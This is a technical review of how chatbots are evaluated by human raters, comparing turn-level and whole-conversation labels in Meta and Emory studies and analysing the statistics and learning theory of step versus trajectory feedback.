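Excluding the greeting matters most for the two chatbots that differ in size. Participants preferred the larger chatbot's first reply only 26% of the time, apparently because it said "Hi" or "Hello" back less often. The larger chatbot won 48% of choices when that turn was counted and 52% when it was excluded, which changes which chatbot comes out ahead. Its winner-takes-all score was 49%.

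The estimate of hours for paired dialogues has a different weakness because it relies on reusing conversations. The researchers allowed any conversation with one chatbot to be paired with any conversation with the other, so 20 conversations with each can supply 400 comparisons. This saves a lot of labour, but rating the same conversations more times doesn't show how a chatbot would behave in a new one. Li and colleagues had recommended showing each conversation only once where possible, because more varied pairs made their results more repeatable.

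### Do the last turns count for more?

Participants who rated turns also gave a final score, so Smith and colleagues fitted a linear regression to find how much the rating of each of the six replies counted towards that score. PARADISE had applied the same technique to whole calls. The turn ratings and the final scores were both averages over the three questions. Later replies generally had higher weights, which suggests a recency effect, in which people may give more weight to what they saw last.

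Psychologists have found that people can give more weight to either the first or the latest information they receive. In 1946 Solomon Asch demonstrated a primacy effect by showing that the same list of someone's traits left a better impression when the favourable ones came first. The prediction that both ends of a conversation will count for more than the middle draws on memory experiments with lists. Recency effects are stronger when people judge while the latest information is still fresh, as they do when they score a chatbot as soon as the chat ends.

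If recency affects the final score, a chatbot that starts badly and improves will score higher than one that starts well and deteriorates, even if both give the same number of good replies. Averaging the turn ratings would give both the same score.

The regression result can be explained in other ways. Early replies are mostly pleasantries, so their ratings may carry little information about the chatbot. Participants found 67% of the Reddit-trained chatbot's first replies engaging but only 46% of its sixth, and it received the lowest final scores. When data from all four chatbots are pooled, later turns will predict final scores partly because this chatbot's replies were rated worse in those turns. Participants who mark the sixth reply may also be reacting to the five before it, as in a running rating.

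Results from other systems conflict on whether later turns matter more. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that a successful suggestion in the last turn affected the overall impression more than earlier ones did. Yet in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), a formula predicted users' satisfaction with a session better when it gave more weight to the early turns. Someone looking for information may be satisfied once the answer arrives and care little about later turns, while someone making a booking doesn't know until the end whether it worked. A fixed rule that favours late turns would suit some systems and not others.

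### Mixing turn and dialogue labels

Because different methods did best on different pairs, Smith and colleagues tried combining two methods. They used one judgment from the paired turns for every five from the paired self-chats. On preference, the mix gave 80% for length, 54% for size and 69% for fine-tuning. These results are close to those from the self-chats alone (82%, 55% and 66%), and the mix loses nearly all the advantage of paired turns on the fine-tuning pair.

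The mix is a weighted average, so it can never beat the better of its two components. One part at 82% and five parts at 66% average 69%. A different ratio would improve the result for one pair of chatbots and worsen it for another, and a researcher with two new chatbots wouldn't know which ratio to use.

Each participant who rated the turns of a conversation also gave the same conversation a final score, so averaging the two could partly cancel their errors. When turn ratings counted a fifth or a tenth as much as the final score, the average reached statistical significance slightly sooner than final scores alone and much sooner than turn ratings alone.

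### Evidence from later chatbots

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of all five methods on current models. The closest successor is a 2023 Amazon paper, *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, in which Liu, Lange and colleagues tested only turn-by-turn methods, using four chatbots built from GPT-2, a language model older than BlenderBot. They criticised Smith and colleagues for assuming in advance which chatbot was better and for collecting conversations until a difference became significant. They instead decided beforehand what difference would matter and calculated how many turns they needed to detect it.

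When participants chose between two replies, they preferred the larger of two otherwise similar chatbots in 61% of 197 turns. That result was statistically significant, so paired turns can detect a difference in size, at least between those two chatbots. When participants judged single replies, the smaller chatbot scored higher, with 94% of its replies marked appropriate against 87% for the larger one. Liu and colleagues suspect careless raters, who are hard to spot when they can simply approve everything. Participants also selected the top reply in the list 55% of the time and the other 49% (some could select both), so the order has to be random to avoid favoring one chatbot.

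Side-by-side choices also worked better in a recent study of legal documents. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers' choices between two documents matched the intended order far better (average rank correlation of 0.91) than their scores against a list of criteria (0.15), and took less than half the time. The lawyers judged single documents rather than conversations, and a list of criteria is more elaborate than a score from 1 to 5, but the result makes it less likely that single ratings are weak only for old chatbots.

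It is more doubtful that paired turns would still do so well on a pair like the fine-tuning one, because few current chatbots give replies as irrelevant as the Reddit-trained model's. *Soda-Eval* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) found that dialogues written by GPT-3.5, already an old model, were generally fluent and relevant but had recurring problems with coherence and common sense. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024) argues that evaluation should shift to those problems. Incoherence often shows only across several messages, so I expect judgments of whole conversations to become relatively more useful as chatbots improve.

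More recent experiments also show that a single turn may reveal little. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) compared replies from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with a human-written script for a negotiation exercise. At each of 23 turns, participants chose the reply that fitted best. The share who chose the model's reply ranged from 5% at one turn to 68% at another, with no significant trend. But when the same people later rated the replies' overall quality on a five-point scale, the model's fell further behind the script's as the conversation went on, by about 0.03 points per turn, or roughly 0.6 points from start to finish. The study had only 38 participants, and each judged about half of the turns.

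A model's skill in longer conversations can also differ from its skill with single prompts. *TurnWise* (2026) tests this by having an AI judge compare a model's reply in a conversation of several turns with its reply to an equivalent single request. If the conversational reply loses more than half the time, the conversation has made the model worse at the task.

Meta's later evaluations did not always cover whole conversations. For *Llama 2* (2023), three raters judged only the model's last reply for each of about 4,000 prompts, some of which were conversations with several turns. Meta listed rating only the last reply among the evaluation's limitations.

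## Emory's comparison of turn and dialogue labels on 400 conversations

In Meta's experiment, participants rated single turns and readers compared whole dialogues, so it was hard to separate the effect of the unit from the effect of taking part. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), a study at Emory University, used only outside readers. They labeled the same 400 conversations in four ways, two turn by turn and two for whole dialogues.

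### Four chatbots and forty labels

The researchers began with a pilot of six chatbots, in which students held conversations of at least 30 turns. Two of the six, DukeNet and CEM, had done well in earlier tests of single replies, but students rated their conversations an average of 1.9 and 1.1 out of 5. In one pilot conversation, CEM, which its developers had trained to give empathetic replies, answered almost every message with encouragement. When the user asked what it did for work, it said it was sure the user would do great. Several of these replies would look fine alone. The researchers had to adapt both systems for live chat, which may explain part of the drop.

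Forty-six undergraduates then held 100 conversations with each of the other four chatbots. Blender2 is a successor to Meta's BlenderBot, and Blender-Decode is the original BlenderBot with a filter that picks the least contradictory of several candidate replies. BART-FiD-RAG looks up facts before it answers. Emora, which the same researchers had helped to build, relies mostly on handwritten replies. The conversations averaged 30 turns, with about 15 chatbot replies each, compared with six in Meta's experiment. The students scored every conversation from 1 to 5 and, after each pair of conversations, chose the better one.

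Paid annotators who had not taken part then applied the four methods.

| Method | What the reader does | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue scores | Scores the whole conversation from 1 to 5 | 8 |
| Turn scores | Scores each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 | 8 |
| Dialogue comparisons | Chooses between two conversations, or picks neither | 8 |
| Behaviour labels | Marks whether each reply shows a named behaviour | 16 |

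The first three methods use the same eight qualities, including consistency, relevance, grammaticality and overall quality. For 100 of the conversations, a second annotator repeated all the labels so that the researchers could measure agreement.

The table has no equivalent of Meta's paired turns. Finch and colleagues left out turn comparisons because a controlled comparison requires both replies to have the same history, which separate finished conversations don't provide. Whole dialogues can be compared without a shared history because the earlier messages are part of what the reader judges.

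### Yes-or-no labels for named behaviours

The researchers' own method, Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation (ABC-Eval), replaces scores with yes-or-no questions. Annotators mark whether each reply shows behaviours such as ignoring the user, getting a fact wrong or showing empathy. A chatbot's result is the percentage of its replies that show each behaviour.

The main argument for labelling behaviours is that a score is hard to interpret. In an example from Finch's *Enriching Open-Domain Dialogue Models with Predictive Social Commonsense* (2024), a chatbot says it is building a life-size model plane to give to a brother who hates planes. A developer would learn little from a commonsense score of 2 out of 5, but can see from the behaviour labels which two remarks make no sense.

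A label on one turn can also capture a fault that spans several. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) includes a conversation in which a chatbot says it hasn't heard of the singer Doja Cat, then praises her album in its next message and names a producer. The second message is unremarkable by itself, but ABC-Eval annotators see the full conversation, and one of the questions they answer for each reply is whether it contradicts something the chatbot said earlier.

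Self-contradiction labels were more sensitive than general ratings of consistency. They separated five of the six pairs of chatbots at the 0.05 significance level. Consistency scores separated two pairs, whether annotators scored turns or dialogues, and comparisons separated one.

The drawback is that somebody has to think of each fault in advance. After three pilots of ABC-Eval, the researchers noticed that their labels hardly covered emotional understanding, so they added labels for empathy and lack of empathy. Lack of empathy was one of the behaviours most closely related to how much participants liked a conversation. An overall score could have reflected it even without the label.

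### How far annotators agreed

Finch and colleagues found that annotators agreed more on most behaviour labels than on most turn scores, dialogue scores or comparisons. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023), a follow-up by the same team, reports a Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality of 0.29 when annotators scored dialogues and 0.47 when they compared them. For consistency, the figures are 0.36 and 0.51.

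The alphas for behaviour labels can be worked out from counts in the 2023 paper by Finch, Paek and Choi, which covers 1,634 replies with two sets of labels. On self-contradiction, the two annotators gave the same answer for 93.1% of replies. That sounds excellent, but each marked only about 6.2% of replies as contradictory, so two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on just 11.6%. They actually disagreed on 6.9%:

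$$\alpha \approx 1 - \frac{0.069}{2 \times 0.062 \times 0.938} \approx 0.41$$

The same calculation gives 0.44 for commonsense errors, 0.57 for ignoring the user and 0.65 for incorrect facts. Self-contradiction is therefore one of the least reliable behaviour labels, and its alpha is lower than the 0.51 for choosing the more consistent of two dialogues. When one annotator marked a reply as self-contradictory, the other agreed only about 44% of the time.

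Some of the advantage of behaviour labels may come from how the researchers prepared them. Annotators practised each behaviour task on three conversations, read explanations of their mistakes, and could continue only if they made at most one or two mistakes on the last conversation. Finch and colleagues describe no such training for the other methods, which used one-line definitions from *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*. The researchers had also reorganized the behaviour tasks after a first pilot in which annotators had too many labels to keep in mind and alpha was 0.18. Smaller tasks raised alpha from 0.39 to 0.50 among graduate students, though only four took part in each pilot. An equally refined 1-to-5 scale might have done better.

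### Predicting what participants thought

Finch and colleagues tested how well each label predicted the participants' own ratings of overall quality. Labels for empathy, commonsense errors, self-contradiction and ignoring the user were among the better predictors. Grammaticality, switching topics and stating preferences had little connection with quality, and comparisons of specific qualities predicted it least. No label was a strong predictor. Based on the charts, even the best explained only roughly a tenth of the variation in ratings.

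One reason is that people disagree about quality. In the follow-up study, alpha for overall scores was 0.23 between participants and outside annotators, and only 0.29 between two outside annotators. Most of this disagreement therefore seems to come from differences between individuals rather than from whether they took part. Taking part may matter more for comparisons, where alpha was 0.47 among outside annotators but 0.16 between them and participants.

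Finch and colleagues then combined all the labels of each method, except those for overall quality, and found that the behaviour labels predicted participants' ratings best. This comparison somewhat favours ABC-Eval, because it has 16 labels and each of the other methods has seven. In a linear regression on 400 conversations, 16 labels with no relation to quality would appear to explain about 4% of the variation by chance, and seven would appear to explain just under 2%. Because the analysis leaves out the overall quality labels, it also doesn't show whether a reader's single overall score would have predicted participants' ratings as well as the 16 behaviour labels did.

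The same analysis tested whether each label within a method adds information the others lack. Turn scores and behaviour labels mostly did. Dialogue scores overlapped much more, as if readers formed a general opinion of the conversation and repeated it on several labels. Finch and colleagues concluded that dialogue-level judgments are "ill-suited for dimensional evaluation", that is, for measuring separate qualities of a chatbot.

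However, the methods differed in how scores were assigned to annotators as well as in the unit. One annotator gave all eight dialogue scores for a conversation in a single task, while each of the eight turn scores was a separate task, usually done by a different person. One person answering eight questions in a row is likely to give similar answers, whatever the unit. To isolate the effect of the unit, the researchers would have needed different people to give each of the dialogue scores too.

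### Differences among six pairs of chatbots

The researchers counted how many of the six possible pairs of the four chatbots they could tell apart using each label. They used 32 conversations per chatbot for scores and behaviour labels, and 32 comparisons for each pair. The first three columns of figures below are for overall quality at three significance levels. The last column is the average over all of a method's labels.

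| Method | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Average at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn scores | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Dialogue scores | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Dialogue comparisons | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Behaviour labels | – | – | – | 3.3 |

The weak result for comparisons surprised Finch and colleagues, and it contrasts with Meta's length pair, where comparing dialogues worked much better than scoring them. The small sample partly explains it. With 32 comparisons and no ties, a chatbot has to win 23 to reach the 0.05 significance level, and one that wins 70% of comparisons in the long run would reach it only about half the time. Even so, dialogue scores did better with less reading, because the same 128 scored conversations were used for all six pairs.

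The comparisons also produced few significant differences beyond those expected by chance. Each method was tested on eight labels for six pairs of chatbots, or 48 tests, so it would produce about 2.4 false positives at the 0.05 level if the chatbots were identical. Comparisons produced six significant differences, while dialogue scores produced 18 and turn scores produced 26.

The result for turn scores depends on how Finch and colleagues counted the data. They defined a chatbot's score as the average over all its turns, and its behaviour rates as proportions of turns. The significance tests appear to treat those turns as independent, and the researchers mention no adjustment for turns from the same conversation. Each chatbot would then have about 480 observations from 32 conversations. But a strict annotator or a user who is hard to talk to will tend to lower all 15 ratings in a conversation.

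The usual way to allow for this is the design effect, which measures how much the overlap inflates the variance of an average:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of ratings per conversation and ρ is the correlation between ratings in the same conversation. If ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 3.8. The 480 ratings would then contain as much information as about 126 independent ones, and the test statistics would be nearly twice as large as they should be. The four differences in overall quality were also significant at the 0.01 level, so they would remain significant at 0.05 after the correction if ρ is below about 0.05, but might not if it is higher.

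A simple remedy would be to average the turn scores within each conversation and compare 32 averages with 32 others. Turn scores might still show more differences than dialogue scores, because an average of 15 ratings is less affected by a single careless one. But the reported result, four differences from turn scores and one from dialogue scores, probably favours turn scores too much. The dialogue scores also nearly showed more, with three differences at the 0.1 level.

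A label can separate many pairs of chatbots without being useful. Topic switching and turn scores for grammaticality each separated five pairs, but neither was closely related to how participants rated the conversations. Commonsense errors predicted those ratings better but separated only two pairs, perhaps because all four chatbots made such errors often.

### What each method costs

Finch and colleagues report median working times for each method. Times for the two turn-level methods are totals over several tasks.

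| Method | Minutes | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue scores | 2.8 | Eight scores for one conversation |
| Dialogue comparisons | 4.4 | Eight choices for one pair of conversations |
| Behaviour labels | 15.2 | A reduced final set of labels for one conversation |
| Turn scores | 19.9 | Eight scores for every reply in one conversation |

All 16 behaviour labels took 25.6 minutes. Holding the conversation in the first place took about 8.

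Collecting turn scores takes seven times as long as collecting dialogue scores only when all eight qualities are needed. Each turn-level task, in which an annotator rated every reply in a conversation on one quality, took about 2.5 minutes on average and paid $0.70. Scoring the whole conversation on all eight qualities took 2.8 minutes and paid $0.60. A single dialogue score would take less time, though the annotator would still have to read the conversation. For overall quality alone, the two methods may therefore differ fairly little in price.

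At these speeds, the dialogue scores used in the significance tests would take about 6 hours and the comparisons about 14 hours. Scoring the turns of the same 128 conversations for overall quality would take a little over 5 hours.

Finch and colleagues recommend behaviour labels for measuring separate strengths and weaknesses, despite the expense. For example, the labels showed that Blender-Decode contradicted itself and its users less than the other two chatbots built on language models, as its designers intended. They also showed that about 15% of its replies contained incorrect facts, compared with under 1% for Blender2. A developer with only the overall quality scores would know that Blender-Decode ranked third of four, but not that its designers had reduced contradictions without fixing factual errors.

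The researchers accept that dialogue-level judgments are cheaper and can provide an estimate of overall quality. In the 2024 dissertation, Finch calls overall ratings "coarse-grained yet more efficient" and advises combining them with a few relevant behaviour labels. For a chatbot meant to show common sense, annotators could mark commonsense errors and irrelevant replies, then score informativeness and overall quality.

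The follow-up study gives another reason to prefer scores to comparisons for whole dialogues. With scores, the measured differences between chatbots depended less on whether participants, outside students or paid annotators did the rating. The exception was a group of three chatbot developers, who often reported larger differences than everyone else. The developers agreed perfectly when comparing overall quality, but this result is based on only 11 repeated comparisons.

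### Language models as annotators

Finch, Paek and Choi tested whether ChatGPT-3.5 could supply behaviour labels, using nine of the behaviours and the 1,634 replies that two people had labelled. The model cost about $0.02 per behaviour for each conversation, compared with $0.29 to $1.96 for a person.

The model's labels were not good enough to replace people's. Finch, Paek and Choi measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if an annotator finds most of the cases a person marked and marks few others. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 41 for incorrect facts, while two people scored 68 against each other. For self-contradiction, the model scored 21 and people scored 44. The model also judged that chatbots had ignored the user in 696 replies, while people marked about 170.

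Plain accuracy would be misleading because most behaviours are rare. ChatGPT-3.5 was 83% accurate on self-contradiction, but an annotator who answered "no" every time would be about 94% accurate and never find a contradiction.

In a sample of the model's disagreements with people, its written explanations most often showed a poor grasp of ordinary human experience (23%). It also overlooked earlier parts of the conversation (14%) and applied the definition of a behaviour too broadly (14%). The model did better when the researchers asked about one reply at a time, because it often skipped replies when asked to label the whole conversation at once. Finch, Paek and Choi suspect that the full history may still have overloaded the model. They suggest showing it only the last few turns to check whether the chatbot ignored the user, and comparing the reply with each earlier part of the conversation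 separately to check for self-contradiction.

ChatGPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so these scores are a poor guide to what a language model can do now. The low agreement between people is a more lasting problem. If two trained annotators often mark different replies as contradictory, a model that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong. To test a better model, researchers would need more annotators per reply or a way to settle disputes.

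Later projects have used the approach with newer models. Mendonça and colleagues adapted the ABC-Eval labels after trials with GPT-4. *MEDAL* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 to look for some of the same faults in chatbot conversations in several languages, because paying people to label so many would have cost too much. Even the stronger chatbots in that study had trouble with factual accuracy.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses yes-or-no labels, but to measure how often chatbots behave as if they were human. Three language models each judged 4,800 messages three times for 13 behaviours, producing 561,600 ratings, far more than the Emory team could have paid people to give. A behaviour counted as present if at least two of the three models found it, which reduces the effect of one model's mistakes but not of mistakes the models share.

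## How much one label tells: a ten-turn conversation worked both ways

In Meta's and Emory's experiments, the unit changed along with other things, such as who the raters were and how much training they had. An idealised example can leave those out and show how much we can learn from a turn label and from a dialogue label about which of two conversations is better.

### Ten turns, each 0.3 apart

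Suppose assistants A and B each hold a conversation with ten replies, and A's reply is better by 0.3 at every turn, measured in the hidden scores of the Bradley–Terry model. The arithmetic needs four assumptions:

- A conversation's score is the sum of its replies' scores, so A leads by 3 overall.
- Raters can compare the two replies at each turn, although real conversations diverge.
- Every choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula.
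- A mistake at one turn doesn't make a mistake at another more likely.

A rater then prefers A's reply at any given turn with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or 57%. If a researcher collects one label per turn, goes with the majority and tosses a coin when the turns split five to five, the chance of picking A is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.574^{k}\,0.426^{10-k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\binom{10}{5}\,0.574^{5}\,0.426^{5} \approx 0.68$$

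The value of a dialogue label depends on how the rater arrives at it. A rater who could compare two totals as precisely as two single replies would pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or 95%. Matching that accuracy by majority vote would take about 120 turn labels, or twelve raters each labeling all ten turns.

That asks a lot of the rater, who has to notice ten small differences and add them up without any extra error. A rater who instead forms an impression of the typical reply in effect divides the total by ten, and picks A only 57% of the time. In a middle case, the rater adds up the turns but makes a separate error at each one. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of the number of turns.

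| How the rater judges the dialogue | Noise scale | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the turns with no extra error | 1 | 95% |
| Adds them up with a separate error at each turn | √10 ≈ 3.2 | 72% |
| Judges the average turn | 10 | 57% |

The majority vote, at 68%, falls between the last two. So for the same pair of conversations, dialogue labels can look far better than turn labels or clearly worse, depending on a property of the rater.

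### The break-even point

The noise scale in the table, *s*, divides the total difference *D* before it enters the Bradley–Terry formula. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the inverse of *s* to measure how deliberate a rater is. When the inverse is zero, the rater chooses at random, and when it is very high, the rater always picks the conversation with the higher score.

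To estimate *D* from *n* dialogue labels, a researcher works backwards from the share *p* of raters who chose A. That share has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and it changes by *p*(1 − *p*)/*s* for each unit of *D*. Dividing the variance by the square of that slope gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat D) \approx \frac{s^2}{n\,p(1-p)} \approx \frac{4s^2}{n} \quad \text{when } p \text{ is near } \tfrac{1}{2}$$

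With turn labels the noise scale is 1, so one label on a turn gives a variance of about 4 for that turn's difference. The variances of independent estimates add, so one label on each of *T* turns gives about 4*T* for the total. (These are large-sample formulas. Nobody can estimate a difference from a single yes-or-no answer, but with *m* raters labelling every turn the variance is about 4*T*/*m*.)

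If a researcher collects *T* labels of either kind to estimate the total, dialogue labels give a variance of 4*s*²/*T* and turn labels give 4*T*. Dialogue labels are more precise when *s* is less than *T*. The two are equally precise at *s* = *T*, where the rater judges the average turn, and turn labels are more precise only if raters do worse than that.

But a dialogue label takes longer to produce than a turn label, so equal time is the fairer test. Let *k* be the number of dialogue labels a rater could give in the time it takes to label all *T* turns. Dialogue labels then win only if

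$$s < \sqrt{kT}$$

If reading takes most of the time, as Emory's timings for a single quality suggest, *k* is close to 1 and the break-even point for ten turns is about 3.2, the middle case in the table. If labelling every turn takes three times as long as giving one overall label, the break-even point rises to about 5.5.

Turn labels are also less informative when one person supplies all of them. If that person's errors at any two turns have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect raises the variance for ten turns from 40 to 112, and the break-even point at *k* = 1 rises from 3.2 to 5.3.

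Researchers can estimate *s* by collecting both kinds of label on the same pairs. Meta's results allow a rough estimate. Participants preferred the fine-tuned chatbot in 82% of turns after the greeting, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.5 per turn, or 7.6 over five turns. Readers preferred its whole conversations 70% of the time, a lead of 0.85. If both groups perceived the same differences, *s* would be about 9 (7.6 / 0.85), far above the 5 expected of people who judge the average turn. But the groups probably perceived different things, since participants seem to have noticed irrelevant replies that readers missed. To avoid this problem, the same people would need to give both labels.

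### What a total leaves out

A lead of 3 can also come from a single turn, with the other nine replies equally good. A dialogue label is as likely to favour A as before, but the majority vote now favours A less often, 61% of the time, because nine of its ten votes are equally likely to go either way. If many raters label every turn, 95% of them will prefer A at one turn and about half will at each of the others, which shows a developer where the difference lies. Dialogue labels on this pair can't show that, however many are collected. They would also miss the differences in a conversation where A is much better at the second turn and worse by the same amount at the ninth, since the total difference is then zero.

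Dialogue labels on a lopsided pair say little about the size of the gap, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. Without the assumption that *p* is near one half, the variance from one dialogue label is

$$s^2\left(e^{D/s} + 2 + e^{-D/s}\right)$$

which grows exponentially with the gap. At *s* = 1 it is 4 for two equal conversations, 22 for a gap of 3 and 405 for a gap of 6. Twenty raters would agree unanimously 38% of the time when the gap is 3 and 95% of the time when it is 6, so a unanimous vote could easily come from either. For ten turn labels, by contrast, the variance only rises from 41 to 44, because the gap at each turn is still small (0.3 or 0.6). Dialogue labels from a very precise rater are therefore the best way to find out which conversation is better, but can be a poor way to find out by how much.

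This matters for training because a reward model has to learn how much better one option is, as well as which is better. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, describe exponential dependence on the range of scores as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model that better analysis would not remove. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023), the bound on the number of comparisons can grow exponentially with the number of steps if longer sequences have a wider range of total scores. Comparing single actions by their long-run value avoids this, since two possible next actions usually differ much less in value than two whole sequences do. But raters must then judge long-run value correctly, which people find hard when one of the replies is a clarifying question.

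### When turn scores do not add up

So far we have assumed that a reply is worth the same wherever it occurs. This does not hold when replies repeat or contradict each other. If an encouraging remark is worth 0.5, ten of them add up to 5, although most users would tire of them well before the tenth. Two contradictory statements can each be helpful alone but useless together.

A rater who has read the history can take points off the later reply, as Emory's annotators in effect did when they marked self-contradictions. Adding up the scores then works again, but each score depends on the history, so the same reply may need a different score in another conversation.

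A question that helps only later is harder to score because its value depends on turns that haven't happened yet. One remedy is to score each reply by how well the rater expects the conversation to turn out, but adding up these scores counts the same benefit repeatedly. Suppose a finished plan is worth 1 if the assistant delivers it in its first reply, 0.9 in its second and 0.8 in its third, and that raters always expect delivery in the next reply. An assistant that delivers at once gets 1. If it stalls twice, it gets 0.9, then 0.8, then 0.8 for the plan itself, which adds up to 2.5 even though the result is worse.

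Scoring the change in expectations solves the problem. Each delay lowers the score by 0.1 and the eventual delivery adds nothing, so stalling scores −0.2, which is the actual loss. Jia and colleagues proved more generally that the best policy stays the same if the reward for an action is its advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the system would typically have achieved from that point. If the reward is the expected result itself, training can favour a worse policy. For the same reason, it is meaningful to add up the changes in a running rating but not the ratings themselves.

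In some conversations, such as Amazon's cab-booking example, the overall score isn't the sum of the scores for each turn. In the extreme case, the outcome counts as a success only if every step succeeds. Ren and Xie (2026) proved in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that the number of examples needed to learn from such outcomes can double with every added step. By their bound, getting within one eighth of the best achievable success rate can take more than 256 examples for ten steps and more than 268 million for thirty.

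A combination lock with ten digits, each 0 or 1, shows why. If the lock only opens or stays shut, most attempts reveal almost nothing about the combination. If it clicked at each correct digit, one attempt would be enough to work it out.

A total that depends on the whole history isn't always this hard to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) have a rater score each episode once, at its end, on a scale of several levels. The score can depend on anything that happened in the episode. They proved that their method's average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof requires the score to depend on a known, limited list of features of the whole episode, which for a chatbot might include the number of repetitions. It also requires the system to know already how its environment responds, but a chatbot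 does not know how its users will respond.

### Recovering turn values from totals

When a conversation's score is the sum of its turns' values, labels on whole conversations can reveal the value of each turn, provided the conversations contain enough different combinations of turns. Suppose a conversation with a question and a menu scores 7, one with a menu and an apology scores 4, and one with a question and an apology scores 5. The question must then be worth 4, the menu 3 and the apology 1.

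*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) builds a learning method on this idea. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one episode, such as a whole conversation. After each episode, the system receives only the sum of the rewards and a record of which actions it took in which situations. It then uses least squares, the method behind ordinary linear regression, to find the step rewards that best fit all the totals. The system's cumulative shortfall against the best policy grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the average shortfall per episode.

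The result requires a finite set of situations and actions that recur from one episode to the next. Efroni and colleagues also point out that repeatedly asking users for step feedback may make them lose patience and judge the system more harshly.

The least-squares method fails if the total scores never show how much each reply contributed. Zhan and colleagues prove this with an example that also applies to chat. Suppose every recorded conversation ends with one brief reply and one detailed reply, in either order. Every conversation then scores 1, whether users value only brief replies or only detailed ones. Raters would have no preference in either case, so no number of comparisons would show whether the assistant should give two brief replies or two detailed ones, but a label on a single reply would.

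Both styles appear at both turns in these records, but the problem is that no conversation has two brief replies or two detailed ones. Zhan and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons of whole trajectories is inherently harder than learning from step rewards when the system has only a fixed set of past data.

### When whole-conversation feedback is nearly as good

Two years later, Jia and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They proved that learning from totals instead of step rewards multiplies the data needed by at most a power of the number of steps, not an exponential. The same holds for comparisons, apart from the extra data that lopsided pairs require.

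The condition on the data concerns coverage, which is how well past conversations represent what the improved system would do. Suppose that at each of ten steps, the system that produced the records chose the better of two actions half the time, and the improved system always chooses it. The improved system is only twice as likely to take the better action at any one step, so coverage of single steps is fine, but it is 1,024 times as likely to take all ten. Earlier guarantees for learning from comparisons mostly depended on the ratio for whole sequences, and Jia and colleagues showed that the ratio for single steps is enough.

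Their proof also requires each choice to depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. Past and future are then independent, given the state. If a reward model often overestimated what came before a common state and underestimated what came after it, the errors would cancel in some conversations but not in others, so they would show up in the totals. The example with brief and detailed replies breaks this condition because the last reply was always the opposite of the one before. Had the old assistant chosen each style independently, some conversations would have ended with two brief replies, and their totals would have shown which style users liked.

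The remaining conditions are that the total is a sum of step rewards and that the reward model can represent the true rewards. Under some further technical assumptions, Ren and Xie showed that a learner with only totals needs on the order of *T*⁴/ε² trajectories to get within ε of the best policy over *T* steps, each worth up to 1. The known minimum with step rewards is of order *T*³/ε². In the worst case, ten-turn conversations would need about ten times as many examples with only totals as with step rewards. The break-even calculation gives the same factor. At *s* = *T*, one dialogue label has a variance of 4*T*², which is *T* times the 4*T* from a full set of turn labels.

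Ren and Xie found that comparing whole trajectories preserves this rate, up to constants that depend on the comparison model. Lopsided pairs can worsen those constants, so the result doesn't show that long and very unequal conversations are good to compare.

All of these results except those of Efroni and Elahi concern a fixed set of past data. For a system that chooses what to try next, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, showed that learning from totals again increases the data needed by only about a factor of *T*, as long as a single dataset could cover everything the candidate policies might do. Their method estimates rewards and long-run values together. A system that first fits a reward model and then explores according to it can get stuck, because it may never try the actions that would correct the model's mistakes.

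They also found a problem with only two steps, where the reward at each step depends nonlinearly on *d* features. The number of episodes needed grows with *d*² when the reward for each step is known, but exponentially in *d* when only the total is known. An overall label may therefore not be enough even for a short conversation.

### Why the guarantees weaken for text

A chatbot's next reply can depend on everything said so far, so the state has to include the whole conversation. This satisfies the condition that choices depend only on the state, but it undermines coverage. Two long conversations almost never contain exactly the same text, and seeing a brief reply in one history doesn't count as seeing it in another. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models, coverage of single steps is practically the same as coverage of whole sequences. Their guarantee still holds, but the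 amount of data it requires can be enormous.

Scoring only whole sequences also limits text generation. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that an algorithm that can only sample complete sequences and have them scored may need a number of scores proportional to the sequence-level coverage figure. If only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten yes-or-no choices is good, finding it takes hundreds of attempts on average.

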